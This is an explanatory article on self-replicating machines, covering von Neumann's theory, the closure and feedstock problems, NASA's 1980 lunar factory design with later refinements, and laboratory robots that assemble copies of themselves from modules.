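# Clanking replicators and nanoscale replicators built from scratch: what each requires and why the mechanical kind is hard

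## What a self-copying machine needs

A replicator is a system, such as a living cell, that makes copies of itself from a supply of inputs. Engineers and mathematicians have studied manufactured replicators since the 1940s. A large part of the appeal is that people have to build only the first machine, and the number then grows exponentially. If every machine makes one copy of itself a year, there are about a thousand machines after ten years and about a million after twenty.

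The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced the term "clanking replicator" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized the word "nanotechnology". He used it for a self-copying machine built from ordinary industrial parts, such as motors, gears, steel frames and chips, to distinguish it from replicators whose working parts are molecules.

A clanking replicator must make its parts and then assemble them, and making the parts is the harder job. Making a steel shaft requires a lathe, which has shafts and bearings of its own, and making the bearings requires a grinding machine. A molecular replicator avoids much of this work because, in Drexler's phrase, "atoms come ready-made". Carbon atoms, for example, are interchangeable, do not need to be cut to size, and do not wear out.

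That advantage is real, though perhaps smaller than the phrase suggests. Most loose atoms are too reactive to store, so a molecular machine has to get its atoms from suitable molecules, which must first be prepared. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, twenty years after the original book, Drexler (2006) recalled that sensible versions of the machines he had pictured would have needed specially prepared materials. By then he thought tiny free-standing replicators were needlessly complex and preferred desktop-sized factories.

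The phrase "from scratch" can mean that people designed a machine anew instead of adapting an organism, or that the machine starts from raw inputs. A robot designed entirely by people may still need prefabricated modules to bolt together copies of itself, while a bacterium, which no engineer designed, can grow on fairly raw inputs such as sugar and salts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Douglas Hofstadter, who had raw inputs in mind when he wished for a robot that would mine iron ore, smelt it, cast nuts and bolts, and build its replica from them. A nanoscale replicator "built from scratch" is one that people put together from non-living components, whether or not the replicator itself uses raw inputs.

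### Von Neumann's constructor

Sceptics used to argue that no machine could copy itself, even in principle. *Theoretical Background*, part of a 1980 NASA study of self-copying factories, collects their reasons. Some held that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than a bolt, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Others argued that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would also have to describe itself, leading to an infinite regress.

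The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited stock of loose parts, which it catches, identifies and joins. In talks the year before he had listed eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, and organs that weld and cut. A description, in this world, is a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Write φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. The scheme needs three devices:

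- The constructor, A, reads a chain φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any chain and turns it into two identical chains, without interpreting what it copies.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off, ties things together and cuts them loose.

None of these can reproduce by itself. A machine that can reproduce combines all three, A + B + C, and carries a chain that describes it, φ(A + B + C). C starts B, which copies the chain. C then starts A, which uses up one of the two chains as it builds a new A + B + C. Last, C attaches the remaining chain to the new machine and releases them together. The released machine and chain are identical to the pair that began the process.

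The chain avoids the regress because it describes A + B + C but not itself. It doesn't need to describe itself because B copies it directly as a string of girders, while A reads it as instructions. The machine must do both, because offspring built without a copy of the chain could not reproduce, and copying alone would produce only more chains. Von Neumann also addressed the suspicion that his argument was circular because he defined C by what it does to X and then let X include C. He had already defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose this one.

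Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that the parent ends up without a chain, since A consumed one copy and the offspring took the other. The parent can no longer reproduce, so the number of machines that can reproduce is still one. If B makes three chains instead of two, the process ends with two complete machines, and the population can double. For real machines, *Theoretical Background* recommends a simpler arrangement that keeps a single tape and reads it twice, first to build and then to copy.

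Von Neumann answered the claim that makers can only make simpler things by giving the machine a chain describing A + B + C + D, where D is any further device. A parent without D can then build offspring that have it. This alone does not explain where better plans come from, because the plan for D was already on the parent's chain. But a random change in the part of the chain that describes D passes to every later generation, so evolution can act on it.

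Von Neumann believed that complexity decays below some minimum number of parts, which he guessed was in the millions. That guess does not set a lower limit for replicators. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted machines that could evolve, and he knew that mere copying was easier. A passage in Freitas and Merkle calls a constructor that can build anything "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

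Von Neumann's scheme leaves out nearly everything an engineer would have to provide. It assumes that finished parts drift by, and von Neumann put off the question of energy. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical chapter on these machines, adds that the design has no means of maintaining itself. Von Neumann acknowledged that taking the parts as given threw out half the problem, and that "it may be the more important half".

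### Copies of itself, but from what?

Von Neumann also warned that a theorist can eliminate the problem by choosing parts that are too large. *Theoretical Background* gives the standard example, in which one working industrial robot stands in a long row of others that each lack only a fuse. The working robot picks up a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up as an exact duplicate.

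Freitas and Merkle say that a robot that makes copies of itself from 99.99%-complete robots has undeniably replicated, and they are right under any definition that leaves the inputs open. But the same robot could not replicate in a yard full of steel bar. They use the term "Fallacy of the Substrate" for the belief that a replicator can be defined or described without specifying its inputs. Those inputs might be a hot plasma of mixed atoms, blocks of pure elements, rolled sheet and wire, loose gears and levers, or whole motors and computer chips. A device that turns any of these into copies of itself is self-replicating with respect to that feedstock, so a claim of self-replication is meaningless unless the feedstock is specified.

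Freitas and Merkle direct this criticism mostly at purists, who refuse to count a machine as self-replicating unless it starts from disordered material. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to enthusiasts who announce a self-replicating robot and mention its ready-made modules only in passing. If plugging in a fuse counts as self-replication, the term alone conveys very little, and the interesting question is how much work it takes to turn the feedstock into a copy.

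*Theoretical Background* proposes to measure that work by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. The fuse robot needs only enough instructions to find a fuse and a socket. The estimate is about a million bits for von Neumann's later model, a grid of simple cells with every part already in place, and roughly a million times more for a factory that starts from lunar soil. Program length is a useful measure of complexity but a poor measure of cost, because a replicator with a short program may need expensive feedstock, such as nearly finished robots. Freitas and Merkle remark that replication pays best when the feedstock is cheap.

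### Closure

Engineers use the term closure for the share of a machine's needs, beyond its specified feedstock, that it meets for itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the full report of the NASA study, divides closure into three kinds. Matter closure means that the system can make and assemble every part of itself. Energy closure means that it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to drive the work. Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside control, so a factory on the Moon controlled by operators on Earth would lack it.

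A fourth measure is closure in value, the share of a copy's parts, measured by purchase price, that the machine makes itself. It can differ greatly from closure by mass. Suppose a machine makes 95% of a copy's weight, all of it frames and castings that would have cost $2,000 to buy, and imports the other 5% as chips and bearings for $8,000. Its closure is 95% by mass and 20% by value. Closure by mass matters most where freight is the main expense, as on the Moon, while closure by value matters most in a workshop on Earth.

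A system with full closure breaks no law of thermodynamics, because it still takes in sunlight and ore and gives off waste heat. It gathers and manages those flows without help. Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States, which together can make more factories, as proof that full closure in matter and energy is possible. Those factories prove less about information closure because people run them. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses. That example seems weak, since a virus relies on working computers built by others, and copying a file is far simpler than running a foundry.

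The difficulty in practice is that each gap a designer fills tends to open others. Say that a design begins with P parts, and that making each part requires, on average, r new parts in the form of extra tooling. The tooling has to come from somewhere too, and it calls for r new parts per part in its turn. The full list is then

P(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = P / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

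If r is 0.5, the list doubles. At 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or above it never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath state that r must stay below 1, but concede that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy". According to *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2015), an aerospace conference paper, the machine must produce all its components and all the tools that make them, and standard parts are essential. Using one size of bolt everywhere, for example, keeps r down.

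A system that can make every part may still make too few of them or make them too slowly, so the NASA team wanted designers to check quantity and speed as well. A shop that can cut any gear but needs a month for each one does not have closure in practice.

### Vitamins and the cost of doubling

Few designs aim for full closure at the start. Engineers call what a machine must still import "vitamins". Drexler explained the idea with a rabbit, which can reproduce even though it must get vitamins from its food because its body cannot make them. Freitas and Merkle give the example of humans, who must eat vitamin C, while most other vertebrates make their own.

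Early studies of manufacturing in space, which did not involve replication, estimated that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, so a builder would have to ship only 4 to 10% of the mass. Microchips head nearly every list of vitamins because, as Freitas and Merkle note, citing Friedman, it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. A replicator that made its own chips would have to carry and copy all that equipment. Ball bearings and precision instruments are also on the list.

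The last few percent of closure also require a lot of raw material. To find how many kilograms of soil each kilogram of product needs, the NASA team divided an element's share of the product by its share of the soil, then divided by the fraction that processing recovers. An element that makes up 1% of the machine and 0.01% of the soil, with 93% recovery, requires about 108 kg. The element that requires the most soil sets the figure for the whole machine. A product with the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984 kg of lunar soil per kilogram, and one restricted to 18 elements needed 45 kg. Both reached 90% closure with 14 kg or less, so Freitas and Gilbreath thought importing the last 5 to 10% might well be more economical.

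It is a good choice for one machine, or for a hundred. Doubling changes the sum. Take a machine of 100 kg with 95% closure by mass, so that each copy needs 5 kg of vitamins. After 30 doublings a single machine has become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the vitamins add up to about 5.4 million tonnes. In general, if N₀ machines of mass m with closure c (as a fraction) go through n doublings, the total import is

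N₀ × (2ⁿ − 1) × (1 − c) × m.

Half of all the vitamins are needed in the final doubling, so a shortage comes suddenly. Suppose suppliers can deliver 1,000 tonnes of vitamins per doubling time, enough for 200,000 copies. The first eighteen doublings stay within that supply. The nineteenth would take 1,311 tonnes, so from then on the population grows by a constant 200,000 machines per period. Raising closure from 95% to 99% cuts the imports per copy to a fifth, but this allows only a little over two more doublings. Only full closure removes the import limit, and growth then depends on the supply of ore, energy or space.

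The same arithmetic applies to a factory that expands without producing a separate offspring. Freitas and Zachary (1981) call this growth and keep the word replication for making a complete second unit. The number of machines can more than double in each copying time if every existing machine helps to build the next one, because each new machine then enters service sooner. In the NASA report's table, with a copying time of one year, there are 512 machines after ten working years if each works alone and 12,367 if they pool their labour. The higher figure is a best case, because it assumes that a thousand machines can work on one copy without getting in each other's way.

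### Why small machines copy faster

A replicator's doubling time depends a good deal on its size. A tool moving at speed v over a stroke of length L makes v/L strokes per second, so a tool a tenth of the size makes ten times as many strokes per second at the same speed. An arm with a one-metre stroke, moving at one metre per second, makes one stroke per second. At the same speed, an arm with a 100-nanometre stroke, about a thousandth of the width of a hair, makes ten million strokes per second.

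A small arm handles smaller parts, but the copy it builds is smaller in the same proportion. If the number of parts and assembly motions stays the same, the time per copy is proportional to the machine's length.

Those conditions are doubtful, because a molecular machine that places atoms one at a time has far more pieces to place than a robot that bolts on motors, and a chemical bond may take longer to form than the arm takes to arrive. Freitas and Merkle account for the number of pieces in a calculation about a molecular arm that Drexler designed but nobody has built. The arm has about 4 million atoms, so at a million placements per second it would handle its own mass in about 4 seconds. They estimate that a chip-making machine takes about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, which is several tons, but it does not make another chip-making machine.

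## NASA's 1980 plan for a self-copying factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at Santa Clara University in California spent about ten weeks designing a factory that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself using only lunar soil and sunlight. NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored the work.

The team produced two designs. The engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro designed a field of large factory units, each of which would build three copies and then switch to making goods. Their design needed gigawatts of power from solar cells covering tens of square kilometres. Freitas and Zachary planned a much smaller seed that would unfold on the surface and grow outwards. The seed has a mass and power budget, though Freitas and Gilbreath call its numbers "only crude estimates", meant to show that such a factory is possible in principle.

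### A seed of 100 tonnes

The seed would have a mass of 100 tonnes, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. One reason for not making it lighter was that some equipment is hard to scale down. For example, the smallest practical plant for extracting metals with acid was about one tonne, and the design has two of 1.25 tonnes each.

Five paving robots would melt the ground with focused sunlight to make a basalt-slab floor 120 metres across. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry the soil to the chemical plant. They would dump the waste along the inner edge of the pit, where the paving robots could extend the floor. The factory would spread outwards in this way under a solar-cell canopy three or four metres high.

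| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons that guide the robots | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse and internal transport | 2.1–3.2 | 16–36 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
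| Solar canopy | 22 | none |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The team settled on 1.7 megawatts as its nominal power requirement. The seed has about 10,000 square metres of solar cells, which at 15% efficiency would deliver about 2 megawatts with the Sun overhead. That meets the nominal requirement but is far too little for the top of the range, so the plan works only if the chemical plant uses little power.

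The team chose the one-year copying time at the start as a trial value. It is a "working year", which equals two calendar years in the growth table, presumably because the Sun is down half the time. Unpacking and paving take another working year, so the first copy would be ready about four calendar years after landing.

The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card today. But the estimate covers only storage, and the team did not write the programs that would run the factory.

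### From soil to an aluminium part

Most of the factory's parts would be aluminium, which makes up about 7% of lunar soil. A mining robot would tip the soil into a hopper, and a magnet could pull out the small amount of loose metallic iron. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report on the "Lunar Manufacturing Facility", describes how the plant would then extract the aluminium using hydrofluoric acid. The acid turns the minerals into fluorine compounds. The silicon leaves as a gas, while aluminium, iron, calcium, magnesium and titanium stay behind as salts. Further steps, such as precipitation and ion exchange, separate the aluminium salt from the others. Sodium metal then removes the fluorine, leaving pure aluminium, and the plant would recover the sodium for reuse.

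Hydrofluoric acid also corrodes ordinary pipes and tanks. The team suggested making them from a special carbon steel, on which the fluorine forms a protective layer, or lining them with wax or plastic.

A solar furnace with a dish six metres across melts the aluminium. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, a companion appendix, describes how a casting robot then makes a plaster mould by pressing a pattern into the wet plaster or by carving it. The robot works in a chamber of low-pressure nitrogen because the water in the plaster would boil away in a vacuum. Molten aluminium fills the mould and hardens. The robot then breaks the mould, and a kiln bakes the plaster so that it can set again. A laser trims the one part in ten that needs a closer fit, and a mobile robot takes the finished part to the warehouse or to the assembly robots.

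The factory makes wire by depositing aluminium vapour as a thin sheet and slicing the sheet into strips with a laser. Spun basalt fibre insulates the wire.

The team had no parts list, so it guessed that an average part weighs 100 grams, which means the seed has a million parts. One casting robot would make moulds for all of them in a year, in batches of 100. That allows 52 minutes per batch, or about half a minute per part. The schedule fills every hour of the working year, leaving no time for breakdowns.

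### Why the chemistry dominated

Chemical processing takes 81% of the seed's power in the low estimate and 96% in the high one. The fabrication and assembly areas handle about 100 tonnes of material a year, but the chemical plant has to handle 4,000 tonnes of soil, because the plan allows 40 kg of soil for every kilogram of new factory.

That ratio depends on how many elements the factory needs. Earlier designs for lunar processing plants used less than 2 kg of soil per kilogram of product, but they extracted only half a dozen common elements and could reach only 60 to 90% closure. Freitas had calculated that a factory extracting 84 elements from asteroid material would need 26,800 kg of material per kilogram of product and would take 500 years to copy itself. The NASA team cut the list to 18 elements, which made a one-year copying time plausible. The 40 kg figure is a little low, since the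 team's own closure calculation for those 18 elements gave 45 kg.

The plant recycles most of its working chemicals. Recycling keeps one factory running, but every copy needs a stock of its own, which has to come out of the soil. A scarce element therefore sets a minimum copying time:

minimum copying time = stock needed per copy ÷ (share of the element in the soil × soil processed per year).

Hydrogen worried the team most, because water, ammonia and all the acids contain it. The plan allowed 200 kg of hydrogen per copy, more than a quarter of it in the water for the plaster moulds. Hydrogen makes up about 0.005% of the soil, so a factory processing 4,000,000 kg of soil a year would need at least about one year to collect enough for a copy.

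This hydrogen budget leaves no margin because it assumes that the plant extracts all the hydrogen in the soil. At the 93% recovery that the team assumed in its closure calculation, the plant would extract 14 kg less, a shortfall larger than the 10 kg budgeted for leaks and other losses. The team acknowledged that a major leak could endanger the factory. As remedies, it suggested redesigning the chemistry, processing more soil, digging where hydrogen is more plentiful, copying more slowly, or importing hydrogen from Earth.

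Chlorine is scarcer than hydrogen, at 80 kg a year, but the factory needs less of it. About 7 kg would circulate in the process that purifies boron for electronics. The rest would go into calcium chloride, a salt that dries acid vapours by absorbing roughly its own weight of water. About once a month the plant would heat the salt to drive off the water. Without this step, the plant would use up a year's chlorine in about a month.

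### Closure on paper

The earlier studies that expected 90 to 96% closure relied on Earth for the items that were difficult to make. One design, reproduced by the National Space Society, was for a space factory that would build solar power satellites. About 4,400 of the 100,000 tonnes of its yearly output would come from Earth, and assembly would add another 3,400 tonnes of imports. The imports were materials the Moon lacks and components too difficult to make in space.

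Freitas and Merkle explain that the 1980 team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, and that its design included a 7-tonne plant for making computer chips. The team did not require full information closure, because operators on Earth could direct the factory if its computers could not. Importing the standard "vitamins" from Earth, such as chips and bearings, was therefore a fallback for this design.

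The team wrote a procedure of eleven questions to find gaps in closure. Some cover whether the system can assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract the materials for those parts, and mine the minerals. Others cover transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and power. Each time the answer is no, the designers add a machine and go through the questions again for the longer list of machines. The team admitted that the procedure was cumbersome.

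The NASA study worked through a version of this procedure for chemicals, and boron shows why the last few per cent are so difficult. The factory would need about 4 kg of boron a year, only to adjust the electrical properties of silicon chips. To produce it, the factory would treat a boron mineral with sodium carbonate and sulphuric acid, heat the result, and reduce it with magnesium. It would then combine the crude boron with chlorine and pass the vapour, with hydrogen, over hot filaments. Producing boron therefore added sulphuric acid, calcium chloride and chlorine to the chemicals the factory had to make.

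Making sulphuric acid requires a catalyst, and the usual ones, platinum and vanadium compounds, are too rare on the Moon, so the team substituted iron oxide. Each added chemical also requires vessels, pipes and valves that the factory must be able to make. The acid plant for metals alone has 34 pieces of equipment joined at 111 points, with at least one valve at each. The team could not fully specify the boron process because nobody knew where on the Moon to find a good source of boron.

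After several rounds, the list stopped growing at 18 elements and about two dozen minerals and process chemicals. This is the strongest part of the study, and it makes a fair case that lunar soil can supply every substance the factory needs, although the hydrogen budget shows that the quantities could easily fall short.

The case for parts closure is much weaker. A rigorous check would have required a list of every part in the seed, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team instead used a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make nearly all of them. But the list also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, which on Earth are usually rubber or plastic, and the four processes, as the team described them, produce metal, rock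 and ceramic.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, that a finite number of operations can make those parts, and that an even smaller number of machines can perform the operations. This is true, but it does not show that the set of machines fits into 100 tonnes, because a finite set could still be as large as the industry of a whole country.

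### Smaller seeds and simpler electronics

Later designers tried to send less to the Moon. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, by Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Ottawa, assumes a price of $2 million for each kilogram landed there. At that price, NASA's seed would cost $200 billion to deliver.

Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University completed a six-month feasibility study in March 2004. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, his plan starts with a shipment of only 5 to 10 tonnes, consisting of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. This equipment cannot copy itself, but operators on Earth would use it to build a full self-copying factory covering about a square kilometre. Chirikjian also replaced chips with electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky and slow but far easier to make from lunar materials.

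Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a similar start, with under 8 tonnes of equipment, according to Fabbaloo's *3d printing the key to the solar system* (2016). *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) recounts that they thought a self-copying industry in space could follow within a few decades. It also describes a 2016 concept by Justin Lewis-Weber, in which a small seed copies itself and then makes parts for solar power satellites, along with an electromagnetic launcher to send them into orbit. Lewis-Weber studied the system in simulation.

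A light seed of 5 tonnes saves a great deal of freight, but it has to build most of the equipment that NASA's seed would have brought along, and it depends on people to run it until that equipment is built. Remote control suits this early stage, but Ellery points out that it becomes impractical once the number of machines is growing quickly.

Ellery's own design uses vacuum tubes instead of chips, because a chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex processes. His 2016 version uses iron as the main metal and no aluminium. Nickel, cobalt and tungsten would come from the remains of asteroids that struck the Moon. He would import ordinary salt for its sodium and chlorine, and recycle the chlorine. He considered this dependence an advantage, because people on Earth could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding the salt.

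Ellery (2022), in *Lunar Demandite*, matched each subsystem of a spacecraft to materials that the Moon could supply. He concluded that lunar resources could provide them all, "with certain provisos". His version brings back aluminium, using hydrochloric acid to extract it from the rock. This makes chlorine even more important than it was in the 1980 plan, but Ellery describes the Moon as short of copper, sodium and the halogens, which include chlorine and fluorine. He left two problems for later work: impurities in metals refined from lunar minerals, and alloys whose minor ingredients the Moon can't readily supply.

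A factory could also deal with scarce reagents by using fewer of them. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) describes molten regolith electrolysis, in which a furnace melts the soil and an electric current splits it directly into metals and oxygen. The method needs no acid, but it does need a lot of heat, as well as metal components that would be hard to replace on the Moon.

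The 1980 team rejected nuclear power for its larger design because a plant would be too heavy and too difficult to copy. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead favours fission reactors built from lunar resources, because they would run through the two-week night. Fuel looks like a serious obstacle, since the NASA report's table of soils from the Moon's dark plains lists 0.8 parts per million of uranium, or about 3 kg in 4,000 tonnes of soil. A factory that copied its own reactors would have to find deposits with much more uranium.

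### What people have built

The 1980 team proposed to develop a replicator in four phases. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy must then do the same. In phase B, the robot also assembles other products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it must make the parts itself, including parts for the machines that make them. In phase D, it starts from soil.

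Chirikjian's group built robots that assembled working copies of themselves from finished subsystems, which is close to the start of phase A. It also built simple circuits from transistors embedded in LEGO bricks. With one of these circuits, a conveyor belt fed a line of code to a reader, the circuit translated the code into one of seven movements, and a robot arm picked up components and placed them to copy the circuit. In tests of single steps, the group used stand-in materials to show that an actuator, the part that produces motion, could be put together from cast shapes and molten metal. It also partly demonstrated a way of sorting lunar soil without water.

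Chirikjian concluded that self-replicating lunar factories appear feasible and drew up a plan for the following 10 to 40 years. The experiments are encouraging about the separate steps but provide much less evidence about a complete factory, where each machine would have to work with the imperfect output of the others.

Ellery concentrated on a phase C problem, the electric motor, because lathes, pumps, drills, rovers and 3D printers all need one. His first prototype used wires that contract when heated, inside printed plastic parts whose rough surfaces caused too much friction. A version in aluminium and steel worked, but turned only about once per second. His next motor, a conventional one with coils wound around a core of thin steel layers, ran far better but was not printed.

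Printing the core was difficult. Its steel layers need insulation between them to stop stray currents from circulating through the metal and wasting energy. Ellery's team printed the layers with a laser but joined them with small struts to save money, and the struts gave the currents a path. *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reports that the team later tried printing the rotor and stator, the moving and fixed parts of the motor, from plastic mixed with iron filings. More iron strengthens the magnetic field but also lets more stray current flow, so the team was varying the mixture. Winding the coils and assembling the motor remained separate tasks.

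The electronics were at an earlier stage. Ellery's team built a control circuit with two artificial neurons, simple units that add up their input signals and switch their output according to the total. The circuit steered a small robot around obstacles. By the time of the 2016 paper, the team had not yet printed such circuits, and no one had tested whether vacuum tubes could be made small enough for compact computers.

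## Robots that assemble copies from ready-made modules

Engineers have already carried out the first phase of the NASA team's plan, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts. Simpler devices did something similar in the 1950s, two decades before the plan. These machines show that self-copying by assembly works. They differ in how much of the copy came ready-made and how much they relied on their surroundings.

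### Wooden blocks and model trains

In the 1950s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane inferred from von Neumann's work that a replicator might need as many as 100,000 parts. Freitas and Merkle point out that within three years inventors began to build replicators with about a dozen parts or fewer. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, reported the first in 1957.

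The Penroses cut two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber) and placed them on a track where they could slide but not pass each other. When someone shakes the track from side to side, loose blocks collide but do not join unless the track also holds a pair that is already hooked together. An AB pair sits at a tilt, and when it collides with loose blocks, it tips them so that they hook together as another AB pair. A BA pair produces more BA pairs from the same blocks.

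Lionel Penrose required that the units be able to form more than one structure, and that the only structure to form by itself be a copy of one already present. These conditions rule out ordinary chain reactions, such as a spreading fire.

His later design worked on a flat surface instead of a track. Each unit is a column of five stacked blocks with hooks and levers, and the seed is two columns held together by two hooks. Freitas and Merkle quote his account of how it copies itself:

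1. A loose column bumps into one side of the seed and hooks on. This releases one of the two hooks inside the seed and sets a blocking device, so that only one more column can join.
2. A fourth column hooks on at the other side and releases the seed's second hook.
3. The row of four comes apart in the middle, leaving two pairs identical to the seed. Each pair has one old column and one new one.

Penrose presented the work in Scientific American's *Self-Reproducing Machines* as a way to understand how biological molecules copy themselves. The mathematician Edward Moore built a copy of the basic model in 1962 and found that it worked reasonably well. But the model copies very little information. In the track version, the seed determines only whether A or B comes first, and the shape of the blocks determines the rest.

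Homer Jacobson, a physicist at Brooklyn College, first pictured a machine that would search a junkyard for parts and put them together, but he could not see how to design a motor that picks up a copy of itself and sets it down accurately some distance away. He therefore used self-propelled parts. In 1958 he modified model railway engines to make two kinds, "heads" and "tails", which circulate in random order around a loop of track with several sidings.

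Nothing happens until someone parks a head and a tail together on a siding. When a free head comes past, the parked head signals the tail to switch the track, which sends the free head onto the next siding. The pair then does the same with a free tail. When the new pair is complete, the old one turns itself off and the new one takes over. Only one pair is ever active, so the number of pairs grows by one at a time instead of doubling.

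Freitas and Merkle note that the track provides much of what this replicator needs, including the spacing system, the stops at the ends of the sidings and the cut-offs for the motors. Jacobson also designed a version closer to von Neumann's scheme, in which a third engine carries the plan on a punched card. The machine would punch the same plan into a blank card for its offspring. He apparently never built it.

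### Treads, grippers and cubes

Forty years later, there were still few working devices. The organizers of a 1998 conference on evolvable hardware offered $1,000 for the most original self-replicating machine demonstrated there, and Freitas and Merkle report that nobody entered.

Chirikjian's group, which later studied lunar factories, began with student projects. In a one-semester course in 2002, eight teams of students designed remote-controlled robots that could assemble copies of themselves from subsystems. According to Freitas and Merkle, the rules encouraged the students to keep each subsystem as simple as possible.

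The group's next robot needed no remote control. Jackrit Suthakorn, a graduate student, built it with Chirikjian and a high-school student, Andrew Cushing, in 2002 and 2003. It consists of four subsystems: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The parts for the copy lie at known places on a two-by-three-metre surface. The robot follows painted lines to each part, grips it, carries it to a silver spot and pushes it into place, while magnets and shaped blocks correct small alignment errors. The copy's controller is already programmed when the robot collects it.

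One cycle takes 135 seconds. Twenty seconds after completion, the copy switches itself on, drives to the starting point and begins to build another robot. Freitas and Merkle observe that the robot passes the fertility test in the NASA plan because its copies could also make copies. In more than 20 trials, the only faults were slight gripping errors, which occurred when someone had placed a part badly.

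Working with the roboticist Hod Lipson at Cornell University, Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and colleagues used identical modules instead in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each module is a plastic cube about 10 cm on a side that weighs 625 grams, according to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007). A diagonal cut divides it into halves that swivel against each other, so a stack of cubes can bend. Every cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, Weiss reported in Science News. The microprocessor holds the step-by-step instructions for copying, and sensors detect when a new cube has attached, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The cubes get their power from plates in the table.

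The robot is a stack of four cubes. *Robots master reproduction* (von Bubnoff, 2005) describes how it bends over and sets its own top cube on the table as the base of the copy. The robot then picks up new cubes and stacks them on the base. When the copy grows too tall for the robot to reach the top, the copy bends down to receive the next cube. The researchers supply the cubes at two feeding stations, and the process takes two and a half minutes, according to Assembly Magazine.

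Every cube carries the instructions, so a finished copy could make another if it had a powered table and someone put fresh cubes within its reach. In its 2007 work, the Cornell group aimed for copying over several generations. It also used a computer to search for new designs by trial, variation and selection. The computer looked first for flat robots with suitable shapes and then for the movements that would copy them, and found three robots that could build complete replicas.

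Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, set out to use simpler parts. Their robot assembles six subsystems from a partly structured workspace into an exact working replica. To check how simple the parts were, they counted the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems. They also devised a measure that accounts for how evenly the complexity is spread, so that a design can't pass as simple by concentrating most of its complexity in one part. Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007), in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control*, removed the microprocessor, the most complicated component in the group's earlier robots.

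### Two recent systems from Columbia

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory has tried to build such machines so that they work without the special table. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow by adding modules. The only machines allowed to help with assembly were other robots made of the same modules, and the only supplies allowed were energy and more modules.

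Each module is a 280-gram motorized bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm. It carries its own batteries and receives commands wirelessly. The magnet at each end turns freely, so bars can join at a wide range of angles. The materials for one bar cost more than $200.

In the main experiment, six bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a flat shape with a tail. It crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

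A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. Folding the tetrahedron was the hardest step. Over 37 attempts, the operator learned the controls while the team moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet. The sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded. The team ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did.

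Wyder and colleagues conclude that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, and therefore that the bars could grow even by acting at random. But an operator's success in folding one shows only that the fold is possible. Since none formed in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below about 1 in 700, and it could be far lower.

A further experiment came closer to replication. A finished seven-bar robot climbed onto a platform, reached down through a slot with its spare bar and lifted a flat arrangement of bars by one corner, while the bars below moved into place to complete a tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to find a layout that worked, and the last ten attempts produced three tetrahedra. The new robot had six bars, so it still needed a seventh to match the robot that helped build it.

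Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, made structurally identical copies. Each module has two triangular frames connected by two motorized joints. It holds a battery, a small computer with a wireless link, two strong motors and ten magnets, and it can lie flat or fold up. Three modules make a robot the team calls a trilobite, and five make a seal.

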